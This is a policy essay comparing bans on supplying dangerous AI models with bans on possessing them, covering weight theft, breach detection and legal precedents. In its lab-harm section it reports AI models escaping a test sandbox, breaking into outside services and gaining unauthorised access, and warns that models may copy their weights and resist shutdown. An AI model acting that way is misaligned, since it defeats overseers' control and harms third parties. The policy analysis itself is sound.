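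Limiting data transfers to 10 megabits per second would lengthen the theft of a terabyte of model weights from two hours to more than nine days, which gives guards time to notice. A thief could compress the weights to shorten the transfer, so the limit only delays the theft.

Hosting makes a model's weights harder to secure. A company that keeps Heron purely for research could run it on machines with no outside connection. But customers of a hosted model send requests over the internet, often to several data centres, so the weights have to sit on systems that are connected in some way to strangers. An access ban that steers companies from open release to hosting therefore makes their security a public concern.

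AI is also making attackers more capable. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built with a security firm and protected by many standard defences. The researchers planted no way in and gave the models only a goal. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

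The result does not mean that a criminal could now steal a laboratory's weights for $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections did not work in the simulation, and a router error gave the models an easier start than the researchers intended. Nobody was monitoring the network, whereas a laboratory should have people doing so day and night. But if open models reach this level after another lag of 4 to 7 months, thieves will be able to use equally capable models.

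The model clause proposed earlier does not address theft. It restricts supply, and a company that leaves the weights on a poorly protected server has not obviously supplied them to anyone. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring every holder of a covered system to protect it, including holders that never supply their models. It would still be lawful to hold Heron, but only for those able to guard it.

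### Harm inside the laboratory

Some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened without anyone buying access to a model or stealing one. In July, OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, a closed environment with a limited internet connection for downloading software tools. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that argues for new laws, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get onto the open internet. They used exposed logins to enter at least four public services and broke into Hugging Face. They were outside the sandbox for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

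Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents the attack as proof that an AI system can carry out every stage of an intrusion on a real network by itself. Booz Allen sells cyber defence consulting, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks, but the basic facts are not in dispute.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April. This happened because a contractor had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have.

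An access ban would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's breaches, because the companies were testing their own models. It might make such accidents a little more common, because a company that has to test Heron carefully before supplying it will run more attack simulations, and the models got out during tests of this kind.

A possession ban would have prevented both, but two bills in Congress are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Neither duty depends on supplying the model to anyone, so both could apply in April, when the company's testers discover what Heron can do.

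A kill switch works on the company's servers, but Barnett warns that future systems may be able to copy their weights to other machines and resist shutdown. A model that did this would have left the company without being supplied or stolen in the usual sense.

Deliberate internal use is harder to regulate than accidents, because it is often the reason the company built the model. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could speed up AI research enough to produce a more dangerous successor. An access ban still lets the developer use such a model for that research, and a company that cannot sell a model freely has more reason to use it internally. This strengthens the objection that access bans concentrate power in a few companies.

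The holder of a dangerous AI capability can also be a government. Booz Allen mentions reports that, by mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against government organisations in another Asian country.

This involves far fewer people than can download an open model. But laboratory staff use the newest models first, often before anyone understands what the models can do and sometimes with the safeguards switched off for testing. A licensing authority could reduce the danger by refusing to let a company supply any covered system unless it followed set rules for testing and internal use. The authority would have no leverage, though, over a company that was content to use its model only internally.

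## Detecting a breach

An access ban should be easier to police than a possession ban, because every breach involves somebody outside the company. Sometimes an inspector can be that outsider. How much the inspector can find out depends on how the company supplies the capability.

### Open release

Open release is the easiest breach to notice, since the public can't use a published file unless they can find it. But noticing the release doesn't recover the copies people have already downloaded. If Heron were as popular as gpt-oss-120b, which has three million downloads a month, people would download it about 4,000 times an hour. Even if a regulator had the file taken down within six hours, people would already have downloaded it about 25,000 times.

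Detecting a breach is therefore useful only for punishing the publisher and deterring others. This is simple if the company publishes Heron under its own name. If an anonymous account posts a file under another name, the regulator first has to show that the file is Heron.

### Tracing a file to its maker

The obvious method is to compare the weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so companies that train separately end up with very different weights, and an exact match is nearly conclusive. But the uploader may have changed the file, since people routinely fine-tune models, prune them (cut parts out), quantise them (store the numbers less precisely) or merge them with other models.

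*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on copies altered in these ways. Some comparisons of weights gave clearly lower similarity scores after extensive fine-tuning. The paper's own method compares how the models compute rather than their weights, and its scores stayed close to 1, a near-perfect match, for every fine-tuned copy. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word in a prompt and compares how each model's internal processing responds. The largest models in that study had 14 billion weights, compared with roughly 120 billion in gpt-oss-120b.

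A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, such as an odd answer that only its model gives to a secret prompt. In tests reported in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their fingerprints after ordinary fine-tuning, and the fingerprints also survived quantisation. An inspector can look for such a fingerprint by sending prompts, without seeing the weights.

Fingerprinting schemes have mostly been tested against people who alter a model for their own purposes, not to disguise it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a determined host could defeat all ten recent schemes they attacked and still have a useful model. Inspectors would probably identify a copy that somebody had casually fine-tuned, but might miss one that a professional had disguised.

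Even a good match shows only where the file came from. The publisher could be the company, a thief, or a contractor who received the file lawfully. The company could narrow this down by planting a different mark in each recipient's copy. A partial match is harder to interpret, because it could also result from distillation.

The regulator also needs something to compare the file with, which a guilty company has a strong incentive to withhold. A licensing law could require developers to deposit fingerprints of covered models in advance.

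### Posing as a customer

For hosted access, inspectors can simply open accounts. Suppose the company may supply unguarded Heron only to vetted users, but it wrongly serves 5% of unvetted accounts. An inspector opens 60 accounts without credentials and asks each for help that only vetted users should get. The chance that at least one account gets it is:

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

The inspector doesn't need the company's permission or access to its servers, and can often test a foreign provider from home. Rarer failures take more tests to detect. If the company wrongly serves 1% of accounts, 60 tests have only a 45% chance of exposing it, and the inspector needs about 300 for a 95% chance.

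The formula holds only if the tests are independent and the test accounts are typical of unvetted accounts. If all the failures come from one careless reseller, opening 60 accounts on the company's own website will not detect them. Or suppose the inspector opens accounts in twelve batches of five, and the accounts in each batch share a payment card and succeed or fail together. The 60 tests then count as only 12 independent tests, and the chance of detection falls to 46%. Inspectors should therefore vary the resellers, countries and payment methods they use.

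A dishonest provider could also recognise the testers and follow the rules only for them. If it recognises each tester separately with a fixed probability, the results are:

| Share of testers recognised | Chance that 60 tests expose a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 26% |
| All | 0% |

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot unusual audit questions and send them to the model it is supposed to provide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that internet addresses can also reveal testers, although they think recognising tests may be difficult. A test account should therefore look like any other, with a plausible history of ordinary requests. Where a provider checks passports and selfies, inspectors would need convincing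 false identities to test the checks, which means involving the police or an intelligence service. A careless provider is much easier to catch because it isn't looking for testers.

A single failure in 60 tests is consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.04% to 9%. It would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach of the model clause, which excuses a supplier that took reasonable care.

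Inspectors may also need to know which model is answering. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where its answers, including its mistakes, are distinctive and repeatable. In tests on 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. Of 28 services then checked in ordinary use, seven were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. After the initial set-up, auditing even GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

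A regulator might use such a test to check whether a service sold under another name is really Heron. The test would be worse at detecting missing safeguards, since a version of Heron that no longer refuses anything still has roughly the same factual knowledge.

### Auditing a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes Heron for customers holds the training examples, the altered models and the results of any safety tests. An auditor can pick 60 altered models at random and check whether the company tested each one before the customer used it. If the company skipped the test for 5% of its models, the auditor again has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The company can't give the sampled models special treatment, because it finished the work before the auditor chose them. But it could leave some models off the list it gives the auditor.

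A sensor on the power supply might reveal undeclared training jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside an AI chip to record the current the chip drew for 23.4 hours. He trained a program on the current drawn while the chip was idle or answering requests, then had it flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9% of short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared work, it caught all 188 episodes of training, typically after three seconds.

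The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, a data centre with a sensor on each of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The sensor can distinguish training from answering requests, but it cannot tell customers apart. A fine-tuning service trains models and answers requests all day, so an auditor would have to match each burst of training to an entry on the company's list.

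### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Test accounts reveal only what a company offers to strangers. To find out what it supplies quietly, inspectors have to get inside.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and broad access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short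 of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

These evaluators would be little use for enforcing an access ban, because they are not looking for unlawful supply. An inspector who was would need the list of customers above all, and METR's staff may not see Anthropic's customer data. OpenAI's first assessments concern how its models behave, and how well safeguards work, during training and internal use.

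The companies also choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. But in June, METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

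Voluntary promises are not enough to detect breaches. Six large companies promised in a White House document in September to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that without uniform rules, the companies have most of the power over their evaluators. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from January 2028 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An access ban could also require these audits to check customer records.

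MINT Research also describes a pilot in which AVERI, an auditing institute, arranged for Google's models to be tested with prompts that Google cannot see. Hiding the prompts would make it harder for a company to prepare for an inspector's questions, though the company might still know that an inspection was taking place.

### Reading the logs

To check who received Heron, an inspector mostly needs a list of accounts, with the version each one used, the dates and the evidence of vetting. The contents of requests matter mainly for checking whether the safeguards worked. This protects a lot of privacy, because a government would rarely need to read a hospital's patient records or a utility's questions about its own weaknesses.

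*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a much more intrusive system, with automated classifiers examining every prompt and answer on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research. That would be excessive for an access ban. Inspectors could start with account records and ask for the contents of a small random sample only when they had to check the safeguards.

But a company could keep false logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but change if anyone alters it. Combined with a method for repeating a model's calculations, it would allow a check like this:

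1. The device records hashes of the traffic as it passes.
2. Later, inspectors choose some records at random, and the company sends the matching requests and answers to a secure facility.
3. The facility calculates the hashes again to confirm that nobody has changed the data.
4. It runs the declared version of Heron on the same requests and compares the answers.

In the last step, small rounding differences between chips usually force auditors to accept an approximate match, which leaves room for cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the rounding is repeatable if the auditor has the right information about the original run and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya reproduced answers exactly on different hardware by imitating several Nvidia chips in software. If the company had declared the guarded Heron but given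 a favoured customer a version retrained to answer everything, the answers would not match. If it had only turned off the filters outside the model, the facility would have to rerun those filters as well to detect the change.

Even then, inspectors would know only what the company sent, not who was really at the other end.

### Private transfers

Suppose the company gives Heron to an allied defence ministry without a licence. An engineer copies the weights onto a drive and carries it there. No website lists the file, and no test account can reach it. A device monitoring the network links would miss the drive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves physical monitoring for secret communication devices to others.

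Barnett warns that even after finding the first copy, inspectors could hardly verify that nobody had copied it again. Intelligence services took years to expose the Khan network, even though it shipped metal parts, which are easier to detect than digital copies.

The company could also host Heron privately for the ministry, without handing over the weights. Baker and colleagues note that checks on public products would miss this kind of service. Their own proposals cover uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that a small deployment could fall within power sensors' margin of error. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly concludes that, because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors monitoring what models are asked to do could be confident only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

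Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, but the effectiveness of these methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 98% if 200 people work on a secret training project, but only 6% if three people are involved in copying a file.

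### Compared with a possession ban

Verifying a possession ban means checking whether anyone is training or storing a forbidden model, and whether those who agreed to delete theirs have done so.

Training is the most visible of these, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues would find the chips through sales records, power monitoring, intelligence and short-notice inspections, then give inspectors continuing physical access. Kimpson's sensor would be more useful here than at a fine-tuning service, since any training at a site that had declared none would be suspicious. The data centres must still be found first, and governments may not want to let rivals into military sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep mistrust.

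The technology for detecting a breach is only partly ready. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification: features built into chips, devices on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that states could get round the technical layers until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that power monitoring, cloud records and physical inspection can be used now. The tools treaties need most, which are meters inside chips, proofs of what a training run involved and hardware off-switches, are still at the research stage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

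Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of many such measures. High means no technological hurdle remains, Medium means the measure needs significant work, and Low means no working prototype exists. The last column shows which ban each measure would mainly help.

| Measure | Readiness | Mainly useful for |
|---|---|---|
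| Limits on open release | High | Access ban |
| Controlled access for a limited set of users | High | Access ban |
| Outside tests of models | High | Both |
| Whistleblower protection | High | Both |
| Periodic inspection of data centres | High | Possession ban |
| Auditors inside companies | Medium | Both |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium | Possession ban |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low | Possession ban |

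The grades favour the access ban but slightly overrate it. A government can forbid open release or restrict access to a model without new technology, but it may not be able to detect a secret transfer.

Storage and deletion are far harder to verify than training. Barnett calls verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof records of the training run might not be enough, because a developer could extract the weights from its own supposedly secure hardware. Under an access ban, nobody has to verify whether the company that built Heron has stored or deleted copies, because it may lawfully keep as many as it likes.

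A supplier that wants many customers has to be easy to find, so inspectors can find it too. The claim that access bans are easier to verify is therefore right for open release and for hosted access sold to the public, and mostly right for commercial fine-tuning, provided auditors can see the records.

The claim is wrong for private transfers. To show that the allied ministry has no copy of Heron, inspectors would have to search the ministry's computers, as they would under a possession ban. A possession ban that stopped Heron's training would be easier to verify, because thousands of chips running for months are much easier to spot than an engineer carrying a copy on a drive.

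How much this matters depends on whom the ban is meant to stop. Criminals mostly need a published model or a careless host, and inspectors can watch for both. But an access ban cannot give the United States and China the proof each may want that the other has not given a dangerous model to its army or its allies. A treaty could require members to declare such transfers. Inspectors could not confirm that the declarations were complete, but if a whistleblower later exposed a secret transfer, the government responsible could not excuse it as a lawful transfer it had forgotten to declare.

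## Bans on supplying other copyable things

Governments banned the supply of certain hacking programs, software that unlocks films, encryption and gun designs long before anyone worried about model weights. People can copy all of these almost for free, as they can Heron's weights.

### Hacking tools and passwords

The main international rule on hacking tools is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention. It requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute or otherwise make available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking, or a password or access code that opens a computer system. Possessing either is also a crime. In each case the person must intend the item to be used for an offence, and the article does not cover authorised security testing.

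The drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but thought prosecutors would find it nearly impossible to prove that a program had none. They also rejected covering every program a hacker might use. They compromised on the word "primarily", which would exclude Heron because its makers meant it to be good at programming.

The last paragraph of Article 6 lets a state opt out of most of the article, including the possession offence and even the ban on supplying hacking programs. The state must still forbid selling, distributing or making available passwords and access codes. The mandatory part is therefore a ban on supply, and it covers only the items with the fewest honest uses. The United States opted out for programs built mainly to damage data or disrupt systems, which would include a tool for stopping a water utility's pumps.

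Britain adopted a stricter rule in 2006, when Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act. The current text, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it to be used for hacking. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that somebody is likely to use it that way. Any program or data in electronic form can be an article, according to UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence*, which reproduces an earlier text.

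The section now covers users as well as suppliers. In the original wording, *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, obtaining a tool was an offence only if the person meant it to be passed on. An amendment in force since May 2015, set out in Better Regulation's *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse*, extended the offence to people who obtain a tool for their own crimes.

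The belief test might well cover an open release of Heron, because the supplier need not know which downloader will misuse the file. But it could also apply to anyone who publishes a network scanner, which security teams and attackers both use. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool was built for crime and whether it is widely used for lawful work, so researchers depend on prosecutors' judgment. In a 2020 survey by techUK, a trade body, and the CyberUp Campaign, which wants the Act reformed, 80% of security professionals said they worried about breaking the law. But the survey covered the whole Act, and the ban on unauthorised access probably worries them more than the ban on supplying tools.

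Prosecutors have used section 3A against people who were plainly selling attacks. Adam Mudd wrote Titanium Stresser, a website that flooded other people's computers with traffic for a fee, and its customers launched about 1.7 million attacks. In 2017 a court sentenced him to two years' detention, partly for a section 3A offence.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of police action against such services. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation against many services at once in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. This is modestly encouraging for rules on hosted access, because customers never had the program itself and had to find another seller when the police shut down a server.

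### DeCSS

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids making, importing, offering or trafficking in tools designed mainly to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works, but it does not forbid possessing them. It is close to an access ban, except that it also bans making the tools and, under a separate rule, breaking some locks.

Film companies encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS to stop people copying them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, published DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley posted the program on the website of his magazine, *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, and eight film companies sued him and his company.

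In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld the ban because it targeted what DeCSS does, not any idea it expresses. The order also barred Corley from linking to copies on other sites. Hilden (2001), in *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting*, objected to applying such a rule to a journalist.

The code kept circulating anyway. When the trial judge first ordered Corley to take DeCSS down, in early 2000, Corley posted links to other people's copies instead, and by July his list had nearly 500 links. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. Corley argued that by then an order against him was futile. This troubled the judge, but he replied that accepting the argument would reward people for spreading a forbidden file quickly. That is a good reason to punish a publisher,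 but the punishment doesn't recover copies that have already spread. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

The same ban worked well against a business. 321 Studios sold DVD X Copy, a program that let ordinary customers copy their DVDs. American courts ordered the company to stop in 2004, and it closed that summer. Anyone willing to look could still find free software that copied DVDs, but shops no longer sold DVD X Copy.

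This helped the film companies a lot, because their losses depended on how many people copied discs. A ban that deterred most casual users therefore achieved most of its purpose. Deterring casual users also helps with Heron, since fewer people would try an attack, but a single group that takes the trouble to find a copy can still ruin the water utility.

The ban also frightened people who were not selling anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes Edward Felten, a professor who was threatened with liability if he presented his work on the protection of digital music. The FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in 2001 after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas, and he faced criminal charges for his work on a program that unlocked electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped his case, and a jury acquitted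 his employer. An AI access ban would likely cause the same trouble for researchers who publish ways round a model's safeguards, which is a reason to define what is banned as a working model.

### Encryption on disk and on paper

American export law once treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it, according to Rozenshtein's Lawfare essay. Bernstein sued and won, and in 1999 an appeals court also ruled for him. That ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

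Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Neither man was prosecuted, nor was Phil Zimmermann, though he came closer. His free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad through the internet after 1991, and the government investigated him for three years before closing the case without charges.

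A well-known loophole in the rules let people export source code printed on paper. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995. Supporters later legally took a newer version out of the country as books, scanned the pages in Europe and put a working program online.

Nobody could do that with Heron. If its weights take up a terabyte, like those of the largest open models, and a page holds 3,000 characters, printing them would take:

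2 × 10<sup>12</sup> characters ÷ 3,000 ≈ 670 million pages

This calculation assumes two characters for each byte. It is artificial, but it shows why courts might treat weights differently from Snuffle, which was short enough for a programmer to read and learn from.

Because of the controls, American companies sold foreigners browsers with deliberately weakened encryption. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version, which attackers could break. Customers abroad also had alternatives to American products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) reported 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, though this count cannot show how many would have existed without the controls.

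### Gun files in New Jersey

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files that let a 3D printer make working gun parts. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the file about 100,000 times in two days in May 2013, before the State Department told the company to take it down. By then it was also on the Pirate Bay, a site for sharing pirated films and music.

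In November 2018 New Jersey passed an access ban on such files. The law makes it a crime to distribute them "by any means, including the Internet" to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. It also bans unlicensed people from printing a gun. It doesn't ban them from having the files, so a resident who already has a copy may keep it.

The company had already sued over a warning letter from the state's attorney general, and it also challenged the new law. A dispute over whether Texas or New Jersey should hear the case then took years. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a unanimous appeals court ruled on the free-speech claim on 12 February 2026, more than seven years after the law passed.

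Judge Krause held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use." The company's complaint had listed many kinds of file, from plain text about gun laws to designs a printer can use, without explaining what any of them expressed. The trial court had offered the company a chance to add those details, and it had declined. The appeals court therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether these files were speech.

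Both sides have read a lot into the Third Circuit's ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from the gun-control side, makes the ruling sound like an approval of the law. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the judges accepted that code can be speech. Bloomberg Law's reading is closer to correct, since a company with a better-written complaint could still win.

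The court refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. The justices told New Jersey in September to respond to the petition (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), which is a sign of some interest but not a decision to take the case.

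The law has changed how the company distributes its files. After the attorney general's letter, it took them offline and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives. Since 2020 it has offered them online again through encrypted transfers, but it screens visitors and turns away everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal licence. This is a kind of vetted access, but it controls only the company's own copies, not those that earlier visitors put elsewhere.

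American export law normally exempts published material, but since 2020 the Commerce Department has excluded from this exemption gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer, so posting one online can require a licence. The department could similarly exclude the weights of dangerous models.

### Two British rules on image tools

The British offence on AI tools for making child sexual abuse images, described in the opening section, covers possession as well as supply. The government chose a narrower rule for nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In December 2025 it announced a ban on creating or supplying them, and in January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the ban would go into the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. As announced, the offence targets the businesses behind these tools, not people who merely have one.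 The EU ban that begins in December 2026 also covers users.

There are good reasons for the difference. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to keep a generator of child abuse images, so a possession ban places little burden on honest people. The government still had to propose an exception for approved testers, because AI developers and child-protection charities could not otherwise check whether a model would make such images. Many users of nudification tools are teenagers, and Britain already punishes people who make or share fake intimate images of others without consent, so a possession offence for these tools would mostly add young defendants.

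Both rules depend on what a tool is made for. In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok, a general chatbot, to undress people in photographs, which caused a scandal. Grok's makers did not build it as a nudification tool, so a ban limited to tools designed for that purpose might not cover it.

The child abuse provision is not yet in force, so its effects can't be measured. An American lawsuit gives a rough idea of what action against nudification suppliers can achieve. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites in August 2024. Within about a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. These were hosted services, and the city attorney could find their operators or at least their addresses. He could not have done much about a model that people had already downloaded.

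### What hosting platforms can do

Once a file is public, the sites that store it do most of the practical work of enforcing a supply ban, because a regulator can write to a site such as Hugging Face but cannot visit everyone who downloads the file. The sites can delete the file, block new uploads of it and close the accounts of people who keep trying to upload it.

The big platforms have more power over weights than they had over DeCSS, which was small enough to email. If people downloaded a one-terabyte Heron 4,000 times an hour, the rate used earlier for a popular open model, the host would have to send nearly nine terabits per second. Few companies could do that or would want to pay for it. If the big platforms refuse to host the file, it becomes slower and more awkward to get. But people can still use file-sharing networks, in which downloaders pass pieces of the file to each other,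 so nobody has to send every copy.

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a file-sharing link to the model's weights. Meta sent takedown demands to GitHub and Hugging Face, but copies kept circulating.

Platforms also differ in what they tolerate. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users organised to save the files, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the files were on Hugging Face. A ban that named one platform would only have moved the files, so a ban would need to cover any host that has been told what it is storing, and regulators would have to tell all the large hosts at the same time.

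Platforms also remove files they should keep, because deleting a file is easier than defending it. In October 2020 the American record industry sent GitHub a notice under the copy-protection law about youtube-dl, a video-downloading program used by journalists and archivists. GitHub removed it, then restored it in November after lawyers explained that it did not break any copy protection. A notice system for weights should let the uploader reply and should identify the file precisely, for example by a fingerprint in the public list of covered models.

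American states face an extra obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from much state liability for what their users post but has an exception for federal criminal law. An American access ban meant to bind hosts would therefore work better as a federal statute. Defense Distributed relied on the Act in its original complaint against New Jersey, though not in this appeal.

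### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. If publishing a model's weights is speech, an American access ban has to pass constitutional tests that a ban on selling nerve gas does not.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think weights are probably unprotected. They think the algorithms that train a model probably are protected, as Snuffle was, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one, and they instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code. Mark and Scher say the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to protect object code. But the court left that question open, because Snuffle was source code, which weakens this part of their argument.

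They also give the best objection to their own view, which is that a language model exists to produce language, and it may be impossible to separate the part that works from the part that expresses something. An essay on Lawfare agrees and argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny, their hardest test, to rules aimed at language models. Rozenshtein denies only a *general* right to distribute weights, so there could still be a right in particular cases. A researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can study its internal workings has a much better claim than a company that publishes Heron to win customers.

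Under Judge Krause's approach, a developer would have to explain in its complaint who uses the weights to express or learn something. Some developers could, because researchers study weights and publish what they find. A court that accepted this would still have to decide how much protection to give. *Corley* suggests that if the ban is directed at what a file does, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the rule serves an important government interest and is reasonably suited to it. An access ban on a model that can break into a water utility has a fair chance of passing that test.

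A rule about what a model says would be harder to defend in court. Courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it restricts speech because of its content, and uphold it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher warn that safety tests for language models could fall on either side of the line between speech and conduct, since testers mostly judge text. Heron's skill is easier to present as conduct, because a tester can watch whether a replica pump stops. Some of the proposed red lines come close to banning the supply of models that are too persuasive, and such a ban looks far more like censorship.

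### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are very reluctant to allow one. In 1971 the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that the government can block publication only if it will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. They expect any scheme for classifying AI research to face this test.

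In 1979 the government persuaded a district judge that it had met such a standard, and the judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. After another newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped the case and the order ended.

Mark and Scher place the licensing of open release or API access in a milder category, the administrative prior restraint. A city that requires permits for parades or film shows imposes one. Courts allow this if the scheme has four safeguards, and they may not insist on all of them if the rule is neutral about content and controls only the time, place and manner of speech. The model clause proposed earlier says that nobody may supply a covered system without a licence, so it belongs in this category if weights are speech at all. It needs some repairs:

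| Safeguard | The model clause as drafted | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards for granting or refusing a licence | Figures for deaths and damage, but "materially more help" is vague | A published test with a stated pass mark |
| A prompt decision | No deadline | Sixty days from a complete application |
| Review by a court | No provision | A right to a fast hearing after any refusal |
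| The government must justify a refusal | No provision | The authority must prove that the system is covered |

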